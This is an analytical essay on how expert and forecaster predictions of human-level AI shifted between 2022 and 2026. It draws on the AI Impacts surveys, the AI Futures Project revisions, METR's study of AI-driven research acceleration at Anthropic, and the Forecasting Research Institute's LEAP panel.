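Much of the difference arises because most of the tasks were only a few years away to begin with, so their dates had little room to move. Suppose a task was eight years away in 2022, with a date of 2030. If the wait shrinks by 37%, as it did for HLMI, the task is five years away in 2023 and its date becomes 2028, a shift of two years compared with thirteen for HLMI. The 10% date for HLMI, which was seven years away in 2022, also moved by just two years. If the task's date instead moves by one year, to 2029,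 the wait has fallen from eight years to six, or by a quarter. On this estimate, researchers did revise the tasks less than HLMI, but the gap is much smaller than thirteen to one.

The average also hides differences between tasks, with dates moving earlier for 21 and later for 11. Some of the later moves are probably noise, because only about 250 people answered each task question in 2023 and fewer did in 2022. AI Impacts also kept every task from 2016, including any that AI systems might already have achieved. A respondent who thinks a laboratory could already do a task can't give an earlier date for it, so progress on that task can't show up as a revision.

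A further reason is that HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so its date depends on the hardest ones. AI Impacts also asked about four occupations. Among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, the date for a 50% chance of automating AI researchers came forward by about 22 years. The change was about six years for surgeons, three and a half for retail salespeople, and zero for truck drivers. If researchers had thought that research would be among the last things machines learned, changing their minds about it would bring HLMI much closer without affecting the date for folding laundry.

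Automated research could also bring HLMI forward by speeding up work on everything else, but survey respondents did not appear more convinced of this in 2023 than in 2022. In both years, they were asked whether AI that does nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent called the argument about as likely to be right as wrong.

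### Did different researchers answer?

Recruiting from six venues instead of two could have changed the forecast even if no one had changed their mind. To check this, Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' median dates for HLMI differed by only a quarter of a year. The second group made up about 42% of the sample, so including it moved the combined date by roughly a tenth of a year.

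The check is less clear-cut for FAOL, where the groups differed by 6.3 years. Adding the new venues could have moved the combined date by two or three years, still small compared with the 48-year revision.

Geography could matter more than the choice of conference. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and they made up about 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region was known. But even if the sample had gone from including none of these respondents to including only them, the date would have moved by about 11 years, less than the actual revision. A realistic change of ten percentage points in their share would move it by about one year.

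ChatGPT might also have changed who wanted to respond. Two widely signed open letters about AI risk appeared in 2023, and people alarmed by them might have been more likely to take part and to have shorter timelines. That should have made the 2023 sample more worried than the 2022 one, but it was slightly less worried. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive.

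Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry and those with at least 1,000 citations were underrepresented. Most of these characteristics had no significant relationship with HLMI forecasts. People in Asia responded a little less often than others, so a perfectly representative survey would probably have given a slightly earlier date. These biases would matter for the revision only if they had changed a lot between 2022 and 2023.

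The checks don't cover the change in the survey's completion rate, which rose from 73% of respondents in 2022 to 95% in 2023. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions. Either change could have affected the forecasts, though it is hard to see how they would produce a shift of thirteen years.

### Did the curves create the change?

The published dates also depend on choices in the analysis. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that gamma curves fit badly for more than 15% of respondents. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance.

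Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, and tried other standard curves and a better measure of fit. None of this changed the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

How the curves are combined matters more. Adamczewski took the median of respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean. This lowers the forecast for early years and raises it for late ones, because a minority of very confident respondents no longer pulls the average toward their view. But the date in the headlines, when the forecast reaches 50%, stays about the same.

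Adamczewski used only the 2023 data, so this work doesn't directly test the change from 2022. It does make the fitting method an unlikely cause of that change, since Grace and colleagues used the same method in both years and the 2023 date hardly depends on it. In 2022 they replaced answers of "never" with the latest year anyone else had given, but in 2023 they replaced them with 100 million years. If this difference had any effect, it would have made the 2023 date later.

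One of Grace and colleagues' tests does not use curves. Respondents who received fixed probabilities stated directly how many years away they put a 50% chance of HLMI. With the most extreme answers excluded, the average was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, but the interval was wider, from 13 to 62 years. A difference as large as the one for HLMI would almost never arise by chance, though the figure of thirteen years is much less certain than the direction of the change.

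### HLMI and FAOL still disagree

The medians for HLMI and FAOL were 104 years apart in 2022 and 69 years apart in 2023. The gap narrowed because both forecast waits shrank by about the same proportion, so FAOL was still almost four times as far away as HLMI in 2023.

This gap is very hard to justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is difficult to name an occupation they couldn't take over. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expect AI that can do everything better than humans to sit largely unused for generations. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would help explain the gap, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both FAOL and HLMI. Some may have overlooked this instruction and assumed that FAOL required deployment.

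The questions leading up to FAOL may explain part of the gap. Respondents first considered the four specific occupations and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

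The FAOL date is also unusually easy to move. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, respondents split into two camps, one giving FAOL a probability near zero and the other near one. Very few held the view expressed by the combined median. With this split, the average curve rises slowly around 50%, so the median date can move by decades if a small share of respondents switch camps. This is a reason to put less weight on the 48-year revision than on the 13-year one.

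Most readers have heard only about HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Adamczewski prefers to treat the two questions as different wordings of one question and combine the answers, which gives a median of 2073, 26 years later than the usual headline date of 2047. The 2047 date is therefore a much less reliable guide to when researchers expect human-level AI than the sample size suggests. The revision toward earlier dates is better supported, because both questions kept their wording and the expected wait fell by more than a third on each.

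### Was ChatGPT the cause?

In the fourteen months between the two surveys, GPT-4 came out as well as ChatGPT, and governments began to discuss regulating AI. AI Impacts did not ask respondents why they held their views or whether their views had changed, so the best available evidence of ChatGPT's effect is which forecasts moved.

If language models were responsible, forecasts for tasks involving language should have moved more than the others, and to some extent they did. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks changed by a statistically significant amount, all toward earlier dates. Chance alone would produce one or two such changes. Five of the seven tasks involved language or speech. The other two were turning a video into a three-dimensional scene and using a robot body to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometers. The largest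 changes were about six years for writing a bestselling novel and about five years for giving good answers to questions that have no settled answer.

By a rough count, 12 of the 32 tasks involve language or speech. Forecasts for five of these changed significantly, compared with two of the other 20. If all the tasks had been equally likely to change, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in twenty. The occupations show a similar pattern. Dates for AI researchers, who work mostly with text and code, moved much further than dates for surgeons, who also need skilled hands. Both dates were distant, so the tendency of distant dates to move more easily doesn't explain the difference. However, the confidence intervals for the two changes overlap slightly.

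Language models therefore probably caused a good part of the revision. The surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, or the effect of what the systems could do from that of the attention they received. Researchers' views of progress in their own areas had not changed much. In 2023, 60% said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. This weakly suggests that researchers were reacting more to what they had seen of language models than to faster progress in their own areas.

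Respondents in each survey also disagreed widely. AI Impacts' *2022 ai expert survey results* reports that almost any combination of date and probability for HLMI had someone who roughly agreed with it. Opinions were still far apart in 2023, after ChatGPT, when 15% of respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 4% or less and another 15% put it at 75% or more. The average could have shifted by thirteen years because many people changed their forecasts a little or because a minority changed theirs a lot, and two separate samples can't show which happened.

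### A tournament that ended a month too early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament might have shown how individuals reacted. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some in AI and others in fields such as nuclear war and biological risk. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams, explaining their reasons and trying to persuade each other. The aim was to find out whether argument would bring the two groups closer together, but on AI they remained far apart. According to Grace and colleagues, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

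Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These forecasts were a good baseline because they had a known date and written reasons, and the same people were still available. A follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some participants could answer before the release and others after it.

The follow-up does not provide a before-and-after comparison, because a single median for the whole period mixes answers from people who had not heard of ChatGPT with answers from people who had used it for two months. Separating them would require the date of each answer. Even then, people who reply promptly may differ from those who need several reminders, and splitting fewer than 170 people by date and type of forecaster would leave very small groups.

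Comparing the follow-up with the tournament would avoid these problems, but only for questions worded identically both times, because small changes in wording can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a test from the tournament's research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. To measure ChatGPT's effect firmly, researchers would have had to ask the participants for their "advanced AI" date again in, say, February 2023, with the wording unchanged.

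### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not release the results until September 2026. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on its methods still listed them as coming soon. In the meantime, the answers from October 2023 still served as the current view of the field. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey. That forecast was by then more than two years old and predated the AI systems of 2024 and 2025.

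Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the new survey reached over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054.

That date is weak evidence about whether the revision of 2023 continued. The 2023 respondents had expected AI to write a bestselling novel within ten years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem about 20 years after that, so by about 2053. Researchers in December 2024 therefore seem to have expected a solution no sooner than those in October 2023 did, so the move toward earlier dates had stopped or slightly reversed, at least on this task.

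Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, the forecast date for HLMI moved more than twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast for when AI would prove publishable theorems hardly changed.

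## Reasoning models and the forecasters who publish their revisions, 2024 to 2026

AI Impacts ran its December 2024 survey the same month OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI trained its models on problems whose answers a program can check, and rewarded working that led to correct answers. The first model, o1, came out in preview in September 2024. When the most common of 64 answers counted, o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 13%. o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had scored above 2%.

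For forecasts of general AI, these scores mattered mainly as a sign that overall progress might have sped up. Epoch AI later tested four measures of AI capability and found that three had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. They underestimated how fast progress would be.

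It is hard to say how far o1 and o3 moved the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. The median date on the strong AGI question moved a year and a half earlier between spring 2023 and early 2025, but there is no reading from just before o1's release, so it is unclear how much of that shift came afterward.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo instead moved his forecast later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, went from 2027 to 2028 between summer 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI announced both reasoning models in that period. The delay is understandable because anyone who expects an intelligence explosion within three years must already expect results like o3 along the way, so such results can bring their date forward very little. Each month without something bigger pushes it back.

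### Later dates during 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027. Many readers took 2027 to be the team's median, the date by which they thought this more likely than not. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median falls after the most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Comparing a median the team published afterwards with the year in the title therefore exaggerates how far their forecast moved.

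The Metaculus crowd moved later during 2025 as well, at least on the strong question.

| Reading | Median, strong question | Years away | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around early 2025 | April 2030 | 5.2 | 12% |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | 9% |
| November 2026 or soon after | April 2030 | 3.4 | 18% |

The passage of time alone would have moved the median to about February 2031 by October 2025. The crowd's actual median was more than two years later than that. On the weak question, the passage of time explains the whole change.

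One obvious possible cause is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and many users found a smaller advance than they had hoped for. Two weeks later, Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* why full automation of AI research before 2028 now looked less likely. The argument relied on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is called the model's time horizon.

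Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. There had been no very large jump, even though companies had greatly expanded the training behind reasoning models and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Greenblatt saw some reason to raise the chance of full automation by 2033, because the fast trend now looked more dependable, but gave more weight to the lack of a jump.

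GPT-5 was therefore one of Greenblatt's reasons, but only because it was part of a year without a jump. Greenblatt's argument does not rely on how users received it. There is less evidence that GPT-5 moved anyone else's forecast. Kokotajlo had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before it existed. The two Metaculus readings are about nine months apart, so many things could have caused the change, and disappointment with GPT-5 should probably have moved the forecast on the weak question too.

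The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a quite different reason for moving its own forecast later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. In a reply to a reader on the group's blog, a team member, apparently Kokotajlo, put his own shift at about two years, from 2027 to 2029. He wrote that he was eager to get good real-world data on those early speed-ups to compare with the model's output, and eleven months later he got some.

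### Earlier dates from January to August 2026

The AI Futures Project began publishing regular revisions in 2026, so changes in its members' forecasts are unusually easy to track. Most of these forecasts concern the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
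|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Eli Lifland had underestimated Minerva in Steinhardt's contest. In February, he and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

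*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the move in April. METR had revised its method, and newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. In a simple extrapolation at four months per doubling, his impression of that one model therefore accounts for about six months of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. The rest came mostly from measured trends.

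A chart published the same month shows that other forecasters had made similar revisions. It covers people who had forecast AGI at least twice, with specific dates and some indication of their uncertainty. AGI here roughly means AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with an excellent record, all pushed their forecasts later, and only Todd moved to an earlier date. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026, including the chart's author, moved it earlier.

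The author warned that forecasters defined AGI differently and that some had changed their definition between forecasts. A "superhuman coder", for example, may not be the same thing as AI that can do 99% of remote work. The chart also rounds every forecast to one of four dates: 2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. A forecast from August 2025 appears under "late 2025", so the chart can't show whether anyone reacted to GPT-5. The author also had to guess some of the uncertainty ranges.

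The unanimity of early 2026 is also weaker evidence than it seems. It leaves out people who kept their old dates, and those who revised were reading one another and looking at much of the same evidence, including METR's time horizons. The author took the pattern as a reason to revise further, even though forecasters who can predict their next revision should already have made it.

By August the AI Futures Project had a new way to forecast the Automated Coder, which was to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extend the trend (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.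 After weighing other methods, his median was six months earlier.

Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 was a compromise between two estimates. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April had given an average speed-up of 4, which he thought was probably too high. A METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team worked with test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

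The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica adds that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup.

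Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

since a ratio of 1.9 means an extra 0.9 and AI accounts for 80% of that. The team then used its model to reproduce the *AI 2027* scenario, which, as 凤凰网 reports, reached 1.7 only around April 2027. In August the same group had thought events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Now it put this part of the story five months ahead.

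The November forecasts concern when AI researchers will become superhuman, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on them than on the best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the largest of many influences.

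In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Assuming a constant monthly chance, that implies a forecast in November of about 28% for arrival before the end of 2027. Going from 28% to just over 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which is not much. Lifland moved further. In August he gave the Automated Coder, which has to arrive no later than the superhuman researcher, a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A straight line between those points gives a little under 20% by the end of 2027, and his chance for the researcher could be no higher, so he needed a likelihood ratio of more than 4. The same people published both forecasts, so newcomers can't explain the change.

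### How the team filtered its simulated futures

Each forecaster using the AI Futures Model enters a range for every input, such as how quickly AI takes over coding tasks and how good it is at choosing experiments (which the team calls "research taste"). The model repeatedly draws one value from each range and simulates the years that follow. The forecast is the spread of dates across these simulations, rather than a single date.

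In November the team kept the inputs unchanged and discarded every simulated future that did not match a speed-up of 1.7 from AI in November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule by giving the discarded futures zero probability. In half of the remaining futures, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. The date is so near because a simulated future can reach 1.7 by November 2026 only if AI is already good at research. In the typical remaining future, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and automation then sped up progress further. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the futures that passed the first filter.

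Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, fewer than 4% of futures had reached 1.7 by November and were kept. A calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) helps explain why so few did. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, so AI that helps only with algorithms must speed up algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times to double the overall pace. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to accelerate by roughly the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress.

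On the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast and researchers to work about 4 to 6 times as fast. Kokotajlo's central estimates from August imply that AI would make programmers about 2.5 times as fast by November, and would speed up research as a whole by less than that. Reaching 1.7 would require inputs far from his central estimates. Cotra also allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, which means that doubling overall progress requires a larger speed-up, perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

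So the model was wrong about the quantity that its builders had lowered in December 2025, when they moved their dates later. They also had little good public information. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. 凤凰网 adds that METR thought Anthropic's public report in August had understated the speed-up.

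A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model is also a reason to doubt the model, but filtering does not account for this. It assumes that one of the model's own unlikely futures is correct and takes the date from those futures. Lifland and colleagues treated the model as wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. They also ran simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. These results make 2027 more believable than the filtered model could alone, but they make February less believable.

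### Measurements and demonstrations

Two sensible forecasters can disagree by a factor of five about the likelihood ratio of a new proof or exam score. But METR estimated a quantity that the AI Futures Model already contained, so the team could compare the estimate directly with the model's value and judge how surprised to be.

METR could also have published a low number, as it did when its study of programmers showed a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, whereas companies seldom publish failed demonstrations.

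The forecasts moved in five days because METR's number became public then, but METR found that the faster pace had begun around October 2025, a year before its report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought people should have updated their forecasts sooner, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Wildeford pointed out that the acceleration shows up only when the data include companies' unreleased models, which outsiders normally cannot see.

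Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other companies speed up their own work. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A published curve supports the ratio of 1.9, but there is much less public support for the guess that AI caused 80% of the extra speed, and therefore for the figure of 1.7, which depends on that guess.

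The figure of 1.7 is also sensitive to its inputs. It falls to 1.36 if AI caused 40% of the extra speed rather than 80%, and to 1.32 if the overall ratio is 1.4 rather than 1.9. Either result would be only slightly above what Greenblatt had expected.

For someone outside Anthropic, METR's report is therefore closer to an announcement than to something like ChatGPT, which anyone could try. Suppose a forecaster gives a real speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4% chance beforehand, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the probability that it is real is

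0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the probability would be 77%. These rates are invented, but a reader would need the removed evidence to choose between them. Filtering skips that choice because it treats the reported number as true. A forecaster who had taken Anthropic's own estimate seriously might have started at 20% instead of 4%, and would reach 67% even with the higher false alarm rate. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which also counts in the report's favor.

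### Objections to a date of 2027

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but argues that people are revising their forecasts too quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of faster progress, but Tadepalli suspects that growth in the computing power used for experiments explains it. If Anthropic's researchers had more machines to test ideas on, progress would speed up without AI doing more of the research.

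Tadepalli also objects that the report concerns only AI research. Many people who expect later dates already agree that AI may automate AI research fairly soon. They doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in other fields, where the necessary data is slow to collect. METR did not study that step, so its work gives a forecaster with this view no reason to abandon it. The objection weakens the team's 35–65% estimate for automating all white-collar work much more than its date for a superhuman AI researcher.

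Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the extrapolations with figures from other companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, time horizons extrapolated from capability scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures suggest that models can do less in messy everyday research than their test scores would indicate, which matters for every method that uses scores to predict when research will be automated. They do not contradict METR's finding that scores are rising faster.

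Some people agreed with the direction of the revisions but did not go as far as the team. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others had begun to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

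## The same experts asked twice, 2025 to 2026

Only a few forecasters publish their revisions, and most of these follow AI professionally. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT's release, has since recruited a much broader group that answers questions about AI nearly every month. In spring 2026 it repeated a question the group had first answered in summer 2025. This matched panel included 264 experts and superforecasters, compared with 49 people in the matched panel of 2016 and 2019.

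### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP. The institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The first three waves of questions included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Each wave has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on a wave. Experts explain their answers in writing. They earn about $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy.

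Comparing the same people's two answers removes the effect of newcomers but not of dropouts. The second wave was completed by 23% fewer experts than the first, and those who stayed may have changed their views differently from those who left. LEAP also publishes the group's forecasts, so a panelist who learns that most colleagues expect more from AI may move toward them without having learned anything new about AI.

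The experts who accepted the invitation also differed somewhat from the full group invited. About 28% had ties to the effective altruism movement (a label that here covers anyone working mainly on AI safety), compared with 14% of everyone invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, which hardly changed the published forecasts.

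### A Richter scale for inventions

The repeated question asks how much AI will have changed society by the end of 2040. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. LEAP offered only the top six levels.

| Level | Technology of the … | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | month | a leading brand of windshield wipers |
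| 6 | year | the VCR |
| 7 | decade | credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | electricity, cars |
| 9 | millennium | agriculture, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | epoch | the rise of humans |

Each panelist divides 100% among the levels, and the panelist's expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those percentages. Someone who gives level 7 a 20% chance, level 8 a 50% chance and level 9 a 30% chance has an expected level of 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1. The scale is roughly logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so a small change in the expected level can mean a large change in impact.

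The institute will never score this question, because no one can settle objectively whether AI turned out more like electricity or agriculture. It offered prizes only for thoughtful explanations. A revision on this scale therefore shows how people's views changed, but later events can't show whether they changed by the right amount.

### Nine months later

The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth wave. The averages come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

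| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The names "decade", "century" and "millennium" suggest that each level means ten times the impact of the one below. If so, the experts' revised forecast implies about 1.6 times as much impact as their earlier one, and the superforecasters' about 2.5 times. These figures are at most a rough guide because Silver's scale is loosely defined.

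The average answer can stay nearly the same even when many people change theirs a lot. Suppose that out of 100 panelists, 15 raise their answer by two levels, 11 lower it by two, and 74 give the same answer as before. The average rises by only 0.08 levels, although about a quarter of the panel has moved by two levels, the difference between social media and the Industrial Revolution.

LEAP's results are similar. Among the people who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The actual averages rose by more than 0.08. Either the people who went up moved further than those who went down, or the 74% also drifted upward, and the published figures fit both explanations.

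Some of the large moves are probably noise, since few people remember the percentages they entered nine months earlier. If noise pushes as many people up as down, it could account for all of the 11% of experts whose forecasts fell sharply and an equal share of the 15% whose forecasts rose sharply. That leaves about 4%, or roughly ten people, whose large rise needs another explanation.

The rise in the experts' average is less likely to be noise. The shares of people whose answers rose and fell by more than one level suggest that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 people were experts, because LEAP had only 60 superforecasters. With that many experts, chance would typically move the average by about 0.06 levels, but it rose by 0.20.

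In 2025, 38% of experts considered level 8, the level of electricity, the most likely, and in 2026, 53% did. The average probabilities moved much less, from about 31% to 35% for level 8 and from 32% to 35% for levels 9 and 10 together. These averages cover everyone who answered each wave, so they don't compare exactly the same people, but for levels 9 and 10 they imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The average expert seems to have treated nine months of AI progress as very weak evidence for an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

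Superforecasters started 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below. They may have been catching up with evidence the experts had already taken into account, or moving toward the experts' published forecasts. The second explanation is somewhat less likely, because arguing directly with experts in the 2022 tournament did not close the gap on AI.

LEAP runs often enough to measure reactions to a single demonstration, but this comparison can't, because it uses only two answers nine months apart. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were released in between, and there was a great deal of other news. Panelists sometimes name a cause in their written explanations. In an early wave, one expert reported becoming much more optimistic about AI doing original mathematics after an OpenAI researcher posted an example from GPT-5.

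### Short-term forecasts and results

LEAP's forecasts of test scores are easier to judge. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of them with results in October 2026. The table combines his results with the expert medians and adds METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate.

| What experts forecast | When they answered | Expert median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | summer 2025 | 31% | 40% |
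| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | summer 2025 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | summer 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | late 2025 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The first FrontierMath result was not much of a surprise. The typical expert had given a 25% chance to a score above about 41% at the end of 2025, and the best score was 40%. The large error was in the expected pace after that. Measured by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, experts expected scores to improve by a factor of 2.7 between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. If they had known the 40% result and kept the same expected pace, they would have forecast

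(40 / 60) × 2.7 = 1.8, or about 64%,

for the end of 2027. AI systems reached 94% more than a year before then, improving the ratio by a factor of more than 23 in about nine months. The typical expert had given only a 25% chance to a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

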